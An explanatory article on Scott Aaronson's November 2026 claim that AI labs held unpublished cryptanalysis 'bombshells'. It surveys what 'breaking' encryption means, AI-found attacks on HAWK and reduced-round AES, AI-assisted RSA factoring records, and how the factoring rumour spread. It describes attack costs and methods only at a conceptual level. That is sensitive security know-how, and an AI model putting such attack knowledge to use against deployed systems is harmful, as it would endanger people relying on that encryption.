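# Scott Aaronson's November 2026 claim that AI labs held undisclosed cryptography results

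## What counts as breaking a cryptosystem

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat cryptographic systems. On 25 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs were withholding "one or more bombshells" in cryptanalysis. He did not specify them. A rumour soon followed that a lab had learned to factor large numbers quickly, which would have defeated much of the encryption on the internet. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic instead published a method by which a future quantum computer could, in theory, attack some of the newest encryption standards. Some commentators treated this as a break and others as insignificant, largely because they meant different things by "break".

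Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who studies which problems computers, especially quantum computers, can solve in a reasonable time. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) describes him as a former OpenAI researcher. By his own count he has blogged for 21 years, and he reported in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2* (2026) that he won the first Luca Trevisan Award for expository work in theoretical computer science in May 2026. The readers he usually writes for can consider a theorem a "bombshell" even if it doesn't put anyone's bank account at risk.

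### The hard problems underneath

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which both locked and unlocked the messages. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret beforehand. Each party publishes one key and keeps a related one private. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes what happens when someone visits a website. The site sends its public key, the browser uses it to check the site's digital signature, and the two agree on a key that stays secret even if an eavesdropper records the whole exchange. A shared-key cipher then protects the traffic. All of this depends on calculations that are easy to perform but hard to reverse.

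RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Anyone can multiply 101 by 113 to get 11,413, but finding the two factors from 11,413 alone takes longer. An RSA key uses the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. In RSA-2048, that product has 2,048 binary digits, or bits, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* gives about 2,000 bits as the minimum in practice. The public factoring record is 896 bits, which Ivezic (2026) reported in September in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. An anonymous monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), extrapolates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method.

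ECDSA, the signature scheme that Bitcoin and many other systems use, relies on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a collection of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. The private key is a very large whole number, and the public key is the point that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Shortcuts make it quick to calculate the public key from the private key, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do the reverse, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who could solve it could sign payments in the owner's name.

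Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve them and failed, and a new attack can suddenly overturn that evidence. SIKE, a scheme based on a different branch of mathematics, had passed early rounds of testing at NIST, the US standards agency, before an attack in 2022 broke it in about an hour on a standard PC, according to AI Frontiers.

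A large quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently by exploiting a particular regularity in these two problems. Quantum computers have no such advantage on hard problems in general, and the banner of Aaronson's blog warns readers that they do not work by trying every answer at once. Nobody has built a machine that can run Shor's algorithm at the scale needed. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes present ones as too small and error-prone, though research in 2026 has lowered the estimated requirements. In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht notes that "we're still using RSA" 32 years after Shor's discovery, and he doubts that a useful quantum computer will ever exist.

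Governments are moving away from quantum-vulnerable cryptography anyway, partly because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would deprecate RSA and ECDSA after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to a summary by Encryption Consulting. The replacements are post-quantum systems, which run on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

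The main replacements use lattices, which are grids of regularly spaced points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations in them, where a small random error has been added to the right-hand side of each equation. The elimination method taught in school would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but here it magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

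Plain LWE needs large keys, so designers turned to two structured lattice problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE. Their equations follow an algebraic pattern, which lets one short list of numbers generate a whole block of them. The pattern saves space and time, but it may also help an attacker. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, writes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that unstructured lattices make for less efficient systems but may offer fewer avenues for attack.

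NIST chose schemes based on structured lattice problems. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), ML-KEM, which is used to agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures, depend on ModuleLWE, while FN-DSA, another signature scheme, depends on a related problem called NTRU. ML-KEM is already deployed, with support in Chrome, Safari, most web servers, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH. The signature schemes are spreading more slowly because they are less urgent than key agreement, which has to protect messages recorded now from being decrypted later.

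Many systems that have adopted a post-quantum scheme still run the old one beside it. In this hybrid use, the two sides carry out two key agreements, commonly one on elliptic curves and one with ML-KEM, and mix both results into a single session key. An eavesdropper who solves only one of them learns nothing. Someone who found a flaw in ML-KEM but had only ordinary computers would still have to break the elliptic curve. Someone with a large quantum computer could break the elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the key. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson gave the fact that lattice systems are seldom used alone as one reason why Anthropic's result posed no imminent danger. This holds for today's attackers, but such a hybrid would add little protection against an attacker who could run Anthropic's method, because that attacker would already have a quantum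 computer. The hybrid would instead need a second post-quantum scheme with a different basis, and CIRG does recommend combining schemes whose mathematical foundations differ.

### Four questions in one word

A report that encryption has been "broken" raises at least four questions: which system the method affects, whether it needs a quantum computer, how the computation it requires grows with key size, and whether anyone can run it at the key sizes in use. The answers are largely independent, but coverage in late November often conflated them. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported the rumors about RSA and Anthropic's planned announcement on post-quantum encryption in one article, conceded that the two might be unrelated, and called the timing "striking". Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers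 say*, distinguished between them a day later, after the papers were released.

Which system is broken matters because different systems rely on different hard problems. A fast factoring method would break RSA but not lattice schemes, and it would affect ECDSA only if someone could extend it to elliptic curves. An attack on structured lattices would not affect RSA and might not work on unstructured lattices. Conventional shared-key ciphers don't rely on any of these problems, but an attacker who breaks the key agreement that supplied a cipher's key can still read the messages.

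An attack that runs on ordinary computers is dangerous as soon as someone has the resources to run it, while a quantum attack becomes dangerous only once the necessary hardware exists. That delay gives operators time to replace a signature scheme before anyone can forge signatures. It only partly protects secrets that must last decades, because attackers may already have recorded the encrypted data and could decrypt it later.

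Computer scientists classify methods by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n, such as the number of bits in an RSA key. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^5. It runs in exponential time if the number grows like 2^n, so that each extra bit doubles the work. Quasipolynomial time lies between the two, somewhat above every fixed power and far below exponential. The class P contains the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, and the "Factoring in P" rumour was that factoring is one of them. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as the factors of an RSA number are. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but Aaronson pointed out in *Every call* (2026) that even a proof would not certify RSA, because P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient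 for cryptography built on hard problems. No known theorem, therefore, could refute the factoring rumour.

Statements about growth are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as n increases without limit and leave out constant multipliers. A key in use has one particular length, so the fourth question needs a separate answer. A theoretical break is a method that solves a problem with less computation than was assumed necessary, whether or not anyone could run it. Shor's algorithm has been a theoretical break of RSA since 1994. A practical break defeats a system at real key sizes on existing computers, as the attack on SIKE did.

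Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's result comes from using different standards for what counts as a break. Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", while Ryan wrote that the same quantum algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography". Both statements can be true. Aaronson was talking about how the running time of an attack grows with the size of the problem, and by that standard a problem with a quasipolynomial quantum algorithm no longer counts as hard for quantum computers. Ryan was talking about ML-KEM at the sizes people use.

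The two kinds of break also call for different evidence. Someone with a practical break of RSA could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the factors of a well-known, full-size challenge number, which anyone could check by multiplying. A theoretical break needs a proof. The AI labs have started releasing their mathematical results with a Lean certificate, a version of the proof that the program Lean can check step by step. Such a certificate can show that a formula for the method's running time is correct, but if the formula leaves the constants unspecified, the certificate doesn't show how long the method would take on a 2,048-bit key.

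### The same label, opposite consequences

The examples below use hypothetical attacks to show the gap between the two kinds of break. The benchmark is NIST's guidance on key lengths, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), which rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits of security. Crypto++'s *Security Level* and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* both reproduce its figures. A rating of 112 bits means that the best known attack on an ordinary computer should take about 2^112 operations. A billion machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would need about 165 million years.

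Suppose someone proves that factoring is in P with a method that takes n^20 steps. For a 2,048-bit key, n is 2^11, so the method would take 2^220 steps, far more than the existing attack. The theorem would be historic, but it would not make any RSA key less safe. Now suppose the method takes n^5 steps. The same key would then take 2^55 steps, which one of those machines could finish in about fourteen months and a thousand of them in ten hours. Both methods run in polynomial time, so the headline "Factoring in P" would fit either.

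| RSA key length n, in bits | Best known attack, by NIST's rating | Imaginary method costing n^5 | Imaginary method costing n^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2^112 | 2^55 | 2^220 |
| 3,072 | 2^128 | 2^58 | 2^232 |
| 7,680 | 2^192 | 2^65 | 2^258 |
| 15,360 | 2^256 | 2^70 | 2^278 |

Longer keys would not protect RSA from the n^5 method. Going from 2,048 to 15,360 bits multiplies the work of the known attack by 2^144 but that of the hypothetical n^5 method by only about 2^15, and it makes ordinary use of RSA much slower. The n^20 method would still be slower than the known attack at 15,360 bits, the longest key in the table, and would become faster only at greater lengths. Even the n^5 method could be slower than the known attack if it had a large enough constant factor. If each of its steps required 2^60 smaller ones, the total at 2,048 bits would be 2^115, and the known attack would take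 fewer steps.

The exponent in a quasipolynomial method's cost grows slowly with the input size n. Suppose the cost is n^(log2 n), where log2 n is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. At n = 1,024, which is 2^10, the exponent is 10 and the cost is 2^100. At 2,048 the cost is 2^121, and at 4,096 it is 2^144. An exponential method costing 2^n would need 2^1,024 operations at n = 1,024, so theorists would consider the quasipolynomial method an enormous improvement, even though 2^100 operations are still too many for an attacker to carry out. Tripling the exponent to give n^(3 log2 n) keeps the method quasipolynomial but raises its cost at n = 1,024 to 2^300. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if its advantage appears only at sizes nobody will ever use, and CIRG applied the word to the scale of Anthropic's attack. The exponent in that attack's cost formula also grows with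 a second measure of the lattice's size.

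## Before the claim: AI and cryptanalysis up to 24 November 2026

When Aaronson made his claim, AI companies had been publishing cryptanalysis for about four months, and their work had already ended one scheme's chances of becoming a US standard. Before that, AI had mostly found faults in cryptographic software. For example, the payments commentator David Birch noted in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that the startup AISLE discovered all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the January release of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Programmers can patch such faults without changing the underlying algorithm, but a flaw in the mathematics is harder to deal with because every correct implementation shares it.

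### HAWK and a weakened AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes as experimental. NIST had asked for additional signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK had reached the third round of that process after two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The person running the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice.

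The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the designers had offered this version as a target for attackers, not for real use. Anthropic's code breaks it in a few hours. Against the larger versions, the attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was the main reason to choose it.

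The Hacker News (2026) at first found no independent reproduction of the attack. Later on 29 July, it added that the HAWK team had confirmed the result and withdrawn the scheme from NIST's process. The team had the most to lose from agreeing with Anthropic, so its confirmation is strong evidence.

Anthropic published a second attack the same day, on a weakened form of AES, the shared-key cipher that protects most encrypted traffic. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. The new attack works on seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses. Green found this result much less interesting than the HAWK one. He also doubted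 that the speed-up would hold in practice, since nobody can run the attack to measure it.

The AES result was also harder to check than the HAWK result. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green expected such checking to slow the field down, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. A lab might therefore keep a result to itself for weeks only because it doesn't yet know whether the result is right.

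Months before Aaronson's post, Anthropic disclosed that it held cryptanalysis it had not fully published. It said that Mythos Preview had also found practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. It listed smaller improvements against three other designs and said that it had begun auditing further schemes. It had given the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, about a month before making it public, and had shown advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. Aaronson's claim went further. He called the withheld material "bombshells", whereas Anthropic had said in July that the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES were the strongest it had found.

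The company also asked what researchers should do if a model discovered a flaw that put live systems at immediate risk. It left the answer to future discussions among academics, governments and industry.

Green thought that the new capability had arrived at a good time. He argued that shared-key ciphers are deliberately messy and that intelligence alone probably won't break them. Public-key systems need a far more orderly mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful that work. Too few researchers have examined even the old ones, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. But the world is already replacing its public-key systems and is still choosing among candidates such as HAWK, so public attacks can remove weak schemes before many people depend on them. Green made an exception if AI undermines all the known hard problems, because there would then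 be nothing to move to. His argument also covers only published attacks, since a withheld attack on a candidate scheme does nothing to stop its adoption.

Birch and Green disagreed about how original the HAWK attack was. Birch called it "genuinely new mathematics", while Green, the specialist of the two, wrote that it extended well-known tools and invented nothing fundamentally new. Green's reading is in one respect more worrying, because if thoroughly applying known tools was enough to defeat a scheme that had survived two rounds of review, other schemes may have similar weaknesses.

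### Factoring records and 1,024-bit RSA

Most people thought of RSA when they heard Aaronson's claim, and AI had been in the news about RSA since September. On 3 September, a team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a study of risks to web encryption, estimates that this would take a single graphics processor (GPU) about 4,900 days, worth roughly $400,000. The study credits Cognition's coding system, Devin, with building and operating the software. But Scientific American reported that the factoring seemingly involved no AI, though it noted conflicting accounts from Devin itself.

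There is no such doubt about the next record. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of a 270-digit number and said he had found them with Claude on 19 September. (Some of these challenge numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-896 has 270 digits but is a different number from RSA-270.) Weis, an Anthropic engineer, used idle GPUs, according to Ivezic. Eisele reported in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running around the clock.

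Claude adapted existing factoring software to GPUs and coordinated the computation, which used the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers of this kind on ordinary computers. AI shortened the calendar time of such a project by an estimated factor of about four to eight, according to the study of web encryption, because much of the work is software engineering. Neither September record changed the method or made RSA-2048 feasible to factor.

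The research group Epoch AI had challenged AI systems to find a new factoring algorithm. Its *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* requires a program that factors products of two primes faster than the best existing methods, by a large enough margin that a well-tuned version of an old method should fail. Epoch AI lists the problem as unsolved, though a lab that wanted to keep its method secret would be unlikely to submit it.

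In November, Google DeepMind reported progress against RSA itself, although only at an obsolete key length. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to reduce the computing cost of forging signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and of factoring such keys, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, writes that the computing cost fell by a factor of 3.5 and that a single forgery takes four billion queries. The saving matters to anyone still using 1,024-bit keys, which, according to the study of web encryption, were already exposed to an attacker with about $30 million to spend on computing. It makes almost no difference at 2,048 bits, where a factor of 3.5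 reduces the 112-bit security rating by less than two bits.

Google also released a more theoretical result about factoring on 25 November, the day of Aaronson's post. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system called Cogentic wrote six mathematical papers with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. One proves that a factoring method runs in L[1/3] time. In this notation, L[0] is polynomial time and L[1] is exponential. Apart from constants and slower-growing factors, the exponent in the running time grows like the square root of the key length for L[1/2] and like its cube root for L[1/3]. The best proven running time had been L[1/2] since 1992.

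That is a smaller improvement in attacks on RSA than it sounds, because the number field sieve already ran at about L[1/3] in practice. Mathematicians had lacked a proof that it always would, as Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, noted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). In his reading, Google had proved the existing sieve's running time without unproven assumptions, and the recommended RSA key lengths did not need to change. Faisal presents the paper as a new algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with Guillemet's account, but he also saw no practical threat to encryption. L[1/3] is still far slower than quasipolynomial time, let alone the polynomial time of the "Factoring in P" rumour.

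### The subject missing from OpenAI's release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. On 22 October Birch counted 376 papers and wrote that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence" from the list. He also relayed a report, attributed to unnamed sources, that large AI companies had begun quietly testing whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

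Birch credited an article without naming its author, but his link leads to Aaronson's blog. The October report is not independent support for the November claim, since both reached the public through Aaronson. It also revealed little about Anthropic, which had said in July that it was auditing other schemes. At most, the report added the suggestion that several companies were doing such work and preferred not to talk about it.

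The gap in OpenAI's list could mean that the company had not tried cryptography, had tried and failed, or had succeeded and kept quiet. Birch leaned towards the last explanation. He compared the labs to British codebreakers in 1917, who had read a German telegram to Mexico and arranged for it to leak in a way that hid their success. He argued that anyone able to break an important protocol would have good reason not to say so. But silence is weak evidence, because a lab with nothing to report would also be silent.

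Another omission from the same release shows how hard such gaps are to interpret. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that limits the advantage of quantum computers on yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, wrote that he was surprised not to find it among OpenAI's results. "Surely they tried it," he added, and wondered whether it was so much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model. In this case, the most natural explanation for OpenAI's silence was that its models had not yet found a proof.

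Aaronson also disclosed that the startup had told him about the proof several weeks before the announcement, and that he had kept it secret. So people with unpublished AI results did confide in him, at least when the result concerned his own conjecture. In May 2026 he had already relied on unnamed insiders for a public warning about quantum computers. Once the proof appeared, the public could check what the startup had told him.

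In October, before Aaronson's post, Justin Drake and Vitalik Buterin, two prominent figures in the development of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised the alarm with talk of a "bunker mode". A cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase called Drake's warning "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), in a response linked from The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026). The published evidence on immediate danger favoured the Coinbase cryptographer. Birch's survey that month found that RSA, elliptic curves, full AES and the new post-quantum standards were all still unbroken. Birch also noted that researchers at Meta had spent several years training models to attack the lattice problem behind ML-KEM and could solve only simplified versions.

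### The proofs of 20 to 24 November

On 20 November, days before Aaronson's claim, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bet that the proof would stand. He observed that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

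The proof also came strikingly fast. In August a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of these points that behave as predicted from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, which limits how far any of the points can be from where the full hypothesis places them. The full hypothesis was proved a month later. The evening before the announcement, a dinner companion had asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he had replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

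On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. This conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. They are identical except that the determinant has some minus signs, and the determinant is easy to compute. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs show that computing the permanent requires more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Both lower bounds are quasipolynomial, and Anthropic's is slightly stronger.

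The timing suggests that OpenAI either had a finished or nearly finished proof before Anthropic published, or could produce one within hours of learning that it was possible. Either would reveal something about the labs' private capabilities. If OpenAI already had the proof, a lab was holding at least one major unpublished result two days before Aaronson claimed that labs had undisclosed results in cryptanalysis.

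In the same period OpenAI also determined the exact exponent for multiplying square matrices, as The Defiant reported. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The method taught in school takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, and mathematicians had spent more than fifty years lowering the exponent.

None of these theorems breaks a cryptosystem. Although the Riemann hypothesis is about primes, a proof of it gives an attacker no faster way to factor, because a program that relies on the hypothesis runs at the same speed whether or not anyone has proved it. VP ≠ VNP means that something is hard to compute, which doesn't help an attacker who needs to show that something is easy. The matrix exponent does concern faster computation, but only asymptotically.

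Even so, the proofs made Aaronson's claim easier to believe. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) said that recent mathematical breakthroughs lent the rumours some credibility. Confidence in RSA rests on a long record of failed attacks, and the labs' systems were now solving problems that many capable people had failed to solve. Anyone who had relied on the difficulty of such problems had reason to be less confident. But the labs would have published the same proofs whether or not they had found an attack, so the proofs could not show that an attack existed.

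The AI systems' proofs are also only partial evidence that such systems could break codes, because the proofs confirmed what experts already expected. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, and most theorists believed that VP and VNP differ. A fast factoring method would overturn what experts expect.

AI had also refuted some well-known conjectures. In July Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. A closer parallel to cryptanalysis came in late October, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a hardness assumption that many theorists had accepted. It holds that solving 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n unknowns, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly more slowly than the hypothesis allows. With a million unknowns,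 and ignoring constants, this reduces the exponent from a million to about 270,000, which still leaves the puzzle far out of reach. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

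## 24 and 25 November: what Aaronson wrote and what his sourcing supports

Aaronson made two different statements about cryptography within about a day. He appears to have first passed on a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had learned to factor large numbers quickly. Then, on 25 November, he wrote that he was sure the labs held one or more "bombshells", without mentioning factoring. Some news reports merged the two statements, although he had vouched only for the second.

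### How the factoring rumour surfaced

Aaronson published his post about the proofs of VP ≠ VNP at 5:17 pm Texas time on Tuesday 24 November. The post doesn't mention cryptography. Readers began commenting twelve minutes later, and he seems to have brought up the "Factoring in P" rumour while answering them. BigGo Finance paraphrased the rumour as being that OpenAI or Anthropic, or possibly both, might have found a way to factor large integers in polynomial time on ordinary computers.

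BigGo Finance attributed this to the post of 25 November, which doesn't mention factoring. Two details suggest that the rumour predates that post. Aaronson published the post at 1:01 pm on Wednesday and explained in it that people had been "hounding" him about cryptography, so they must already have had something to ask about. Three hours later, The Defiant ran the headline "Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors", which makes sense only if the rumours were already circulating. Aaronson therefore probably mentioned factoring in the twenty hours between his two posts. BigGo Finance also credits him with the point that a fast factoring method would not necessarily reveal the private keys behind Bitcoin's signatures. That isn't in the post of 25 November either, and may come from the same exchange with readers.

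Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrew Curran, who follows the leading AI companies closely, then said on X that they had heard similar things. Curran said that rumours of cryptographic breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had been circulating for about ten days, according to BigGo Finance. They would therefore have started in mid-November, before Anthropic announced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

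Charles Guillemet of Ledger had heard a broader version, in which several major AI organisations had broken mainstream encryption. He thought it had probably started with the six papers by Google's Cogentic system, which he said "didn't break anything". Besides the paper on factoring, there was one on discrete logarithms, which could have alarmed anyone who knew that ECDSA depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. But BigGo Finance reports that the paper covers only finite fields of small characteristic, a special kind of number system for which a quasipolynomial solution has been known since 2014. Cryptographers no longer consider such fields for practical use.

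Google's papers probably did not start the rumour. By Curran's account, the rumours began about ten days before Google published the papers on 25 November, and the factoring rumour was about OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public evidence that word of the papers leaked early and became attached to the wrong companies, though that is possible. More likely, people who had already heard the rumour connected it to the papers when they came out.

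### The post of 25 November

Aaronson began the new post by saying that his earlier posts and their titles had failed to convey the magnitude of what was happening. Only three of its roughly eighteen paragraphs are about cryptography. Much of the rest describes a dinner on the 24th, when he and his guests sat with their phones out, waiting for the next proof. Before dessert they saw OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In October, OpenAI had published a method that achieves this exponent, and the new proof showed that no method can do better.

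During dessert they saw another result from OpenAI, on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI proved that the minimum, for methods built from a certain kind of simple step, is about N times the square root of log N. For a million points, ignoring constants, that reduces the number of operations by a factor of about four and a half. Aaronson also mentioned a new theorem about quantum proof systems that would have been one of the top results of 2025 in his field, but that he had to remind himself had happened.

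The post's tone is apocalyptic, though partly in jest. Aaronson compared the wait for new papers to the scene at Mount Sinai, joked about nanobots, and suggested that the next day would be a superb Thanksgiving to spend with family and old friends. A reader looking for news about encryption could easily have taken this as a veiled warning. He explained that the past week felt like the beginning of an AI singularity, a runaway acceleration in what AI can do, and he hoped it would stay confined to hard mathematics.

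Aaronson also wrote that he now assumed any proof "directly" from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he learned otherwise, because both companies had repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean certificates. The cryptography rumours had reached him without a proof, and apparently not from the companies themselves. His expertise would have let him judge a factoring algorithm quickly, but with only a rumour he had to judge the people who passed it on.

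### The cryptography passage

Aaronson began the passage by forecasting that AI would produce shocking upper bounds, which in practice means faster algorithms, and that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems." Most of the results he had been celebrating were lower bounds, which are proofs that every possible method for a task needs at least a certain number of steps, and he expected upper bounds as well. He gave no date, named no system and cited no source, and the context suggests that he was extrapolating from the pace of AI mathematics. The Fourier transform result lends the forecast some support, because AI had improved on an algorithm that had stood for about sixty years. The forecast could come true even if no lab had yet found anything, and a result that a lab already held might not break any deployed cryptosystem.

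In the next paragraph he reported what he had heard, and called it "virtually certain" that the labs "are now sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". This is a fairly modest claim, since a single result at a single lab would make it substantially true. Aaronson didn't say how many sources he had beyond "multiple", and nobody else could assess whether they were reliable. He also gave no figure for his confidence, although he had given one for P ≠ NP a day earlier.

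A lab is "sitting on" any result it has found but not yet published, so the phrase need not mean deliberate concealment. BigGo Finance reported that OpenAI said it had proved VP ≠ VNP as early as 6 November, 17 days before it released the proof. A claim in mid-November that OpenAI was sitting on a bombshell in algebra would have been correct, even though the company may only have been checking the proof and writing it up.

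"That area" is ambiguous. It comes just after the forecast, so it could mean algorithms that break deployed cryptosystems, and many readers concluded that the labs already had such algorithms. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the forecast and the "bombshells" together and writes that, in hindsight, a lot of the early talk looks like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. "That area" could also mean cryptanalysis in general, which fits the rest of the passage better. Aaronson went on to write that he was "much, much less confident about the specific nature" of the results. If "that area" meant breaking systems in use, he would already have specified the most important thing about their nature.

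Aaronson wrote that this lower confidence would last "until I either see details or hear directly from someone at a lab". This suggests that neither had happened, and that his sources were passing on what others had told them. Someone at a lab may also have confirmed to him that a result existed but declined to describe it. Even then, he did not yet have a first-hand account of what the result was.

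Aaronson had evidently heard second-hand accounts of the results, though, and seems to have left them out because he distrusted them. He worried that "exact statements of what was done" might have become mangled "in a game of Telephone", and added that he didn't want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumours. That concern is hard to reconcile with his apparent mention of the factoring rumour a day earlier.

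Aaronson told anyone whose main worry was their Bitcoin wallet to look elsewhere for rumours about whether ECDSA was broken, and wrote, "I don't have what you're looking for here." Taken literally, this means that he had no information about ECDSA, though he may just have wanted people to stop asking. His remark is not evidence either way about whether the scheme was broken.

The post therefore left out almost everything that someone responsible for a secure system would need to know. The factoring rumour was much more specific, but Aaronson did not vouch for it.

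| | "Factoring in P" rumour | Aaronson's post of 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI or Anthropic, possibly both | "The AI labs" |
| Target | Factoring, and so RSA | Not stated |
| Computer needed | An ordinary one | Not stated |
| Kind of break | Theoretical; cost at real key sizes not stated | Not stated |
| Publication date | Not stated | Not stated |
| Origin | Not stated | "Multiple reliable sources", not named |
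| Aaronson's confidence | Did not vouch for it | "Virtually certain" that at least one result exists |

### What survives retelling

Someone can reasonably be almost sure that a discovery exists while doubting every description of it, because a simple message survives retelling much better than a technical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who passes the story on has a 99% chance of preserving the gist, that a lab has found something big in cryptanalysis, and a 90% chance of preserving any particular technical detail. After three retellings, the gist is still correct 97% of the time and a given detail 73% of the time. If four details matter and errors in them are independent, all four are still correct only 28% of the time.

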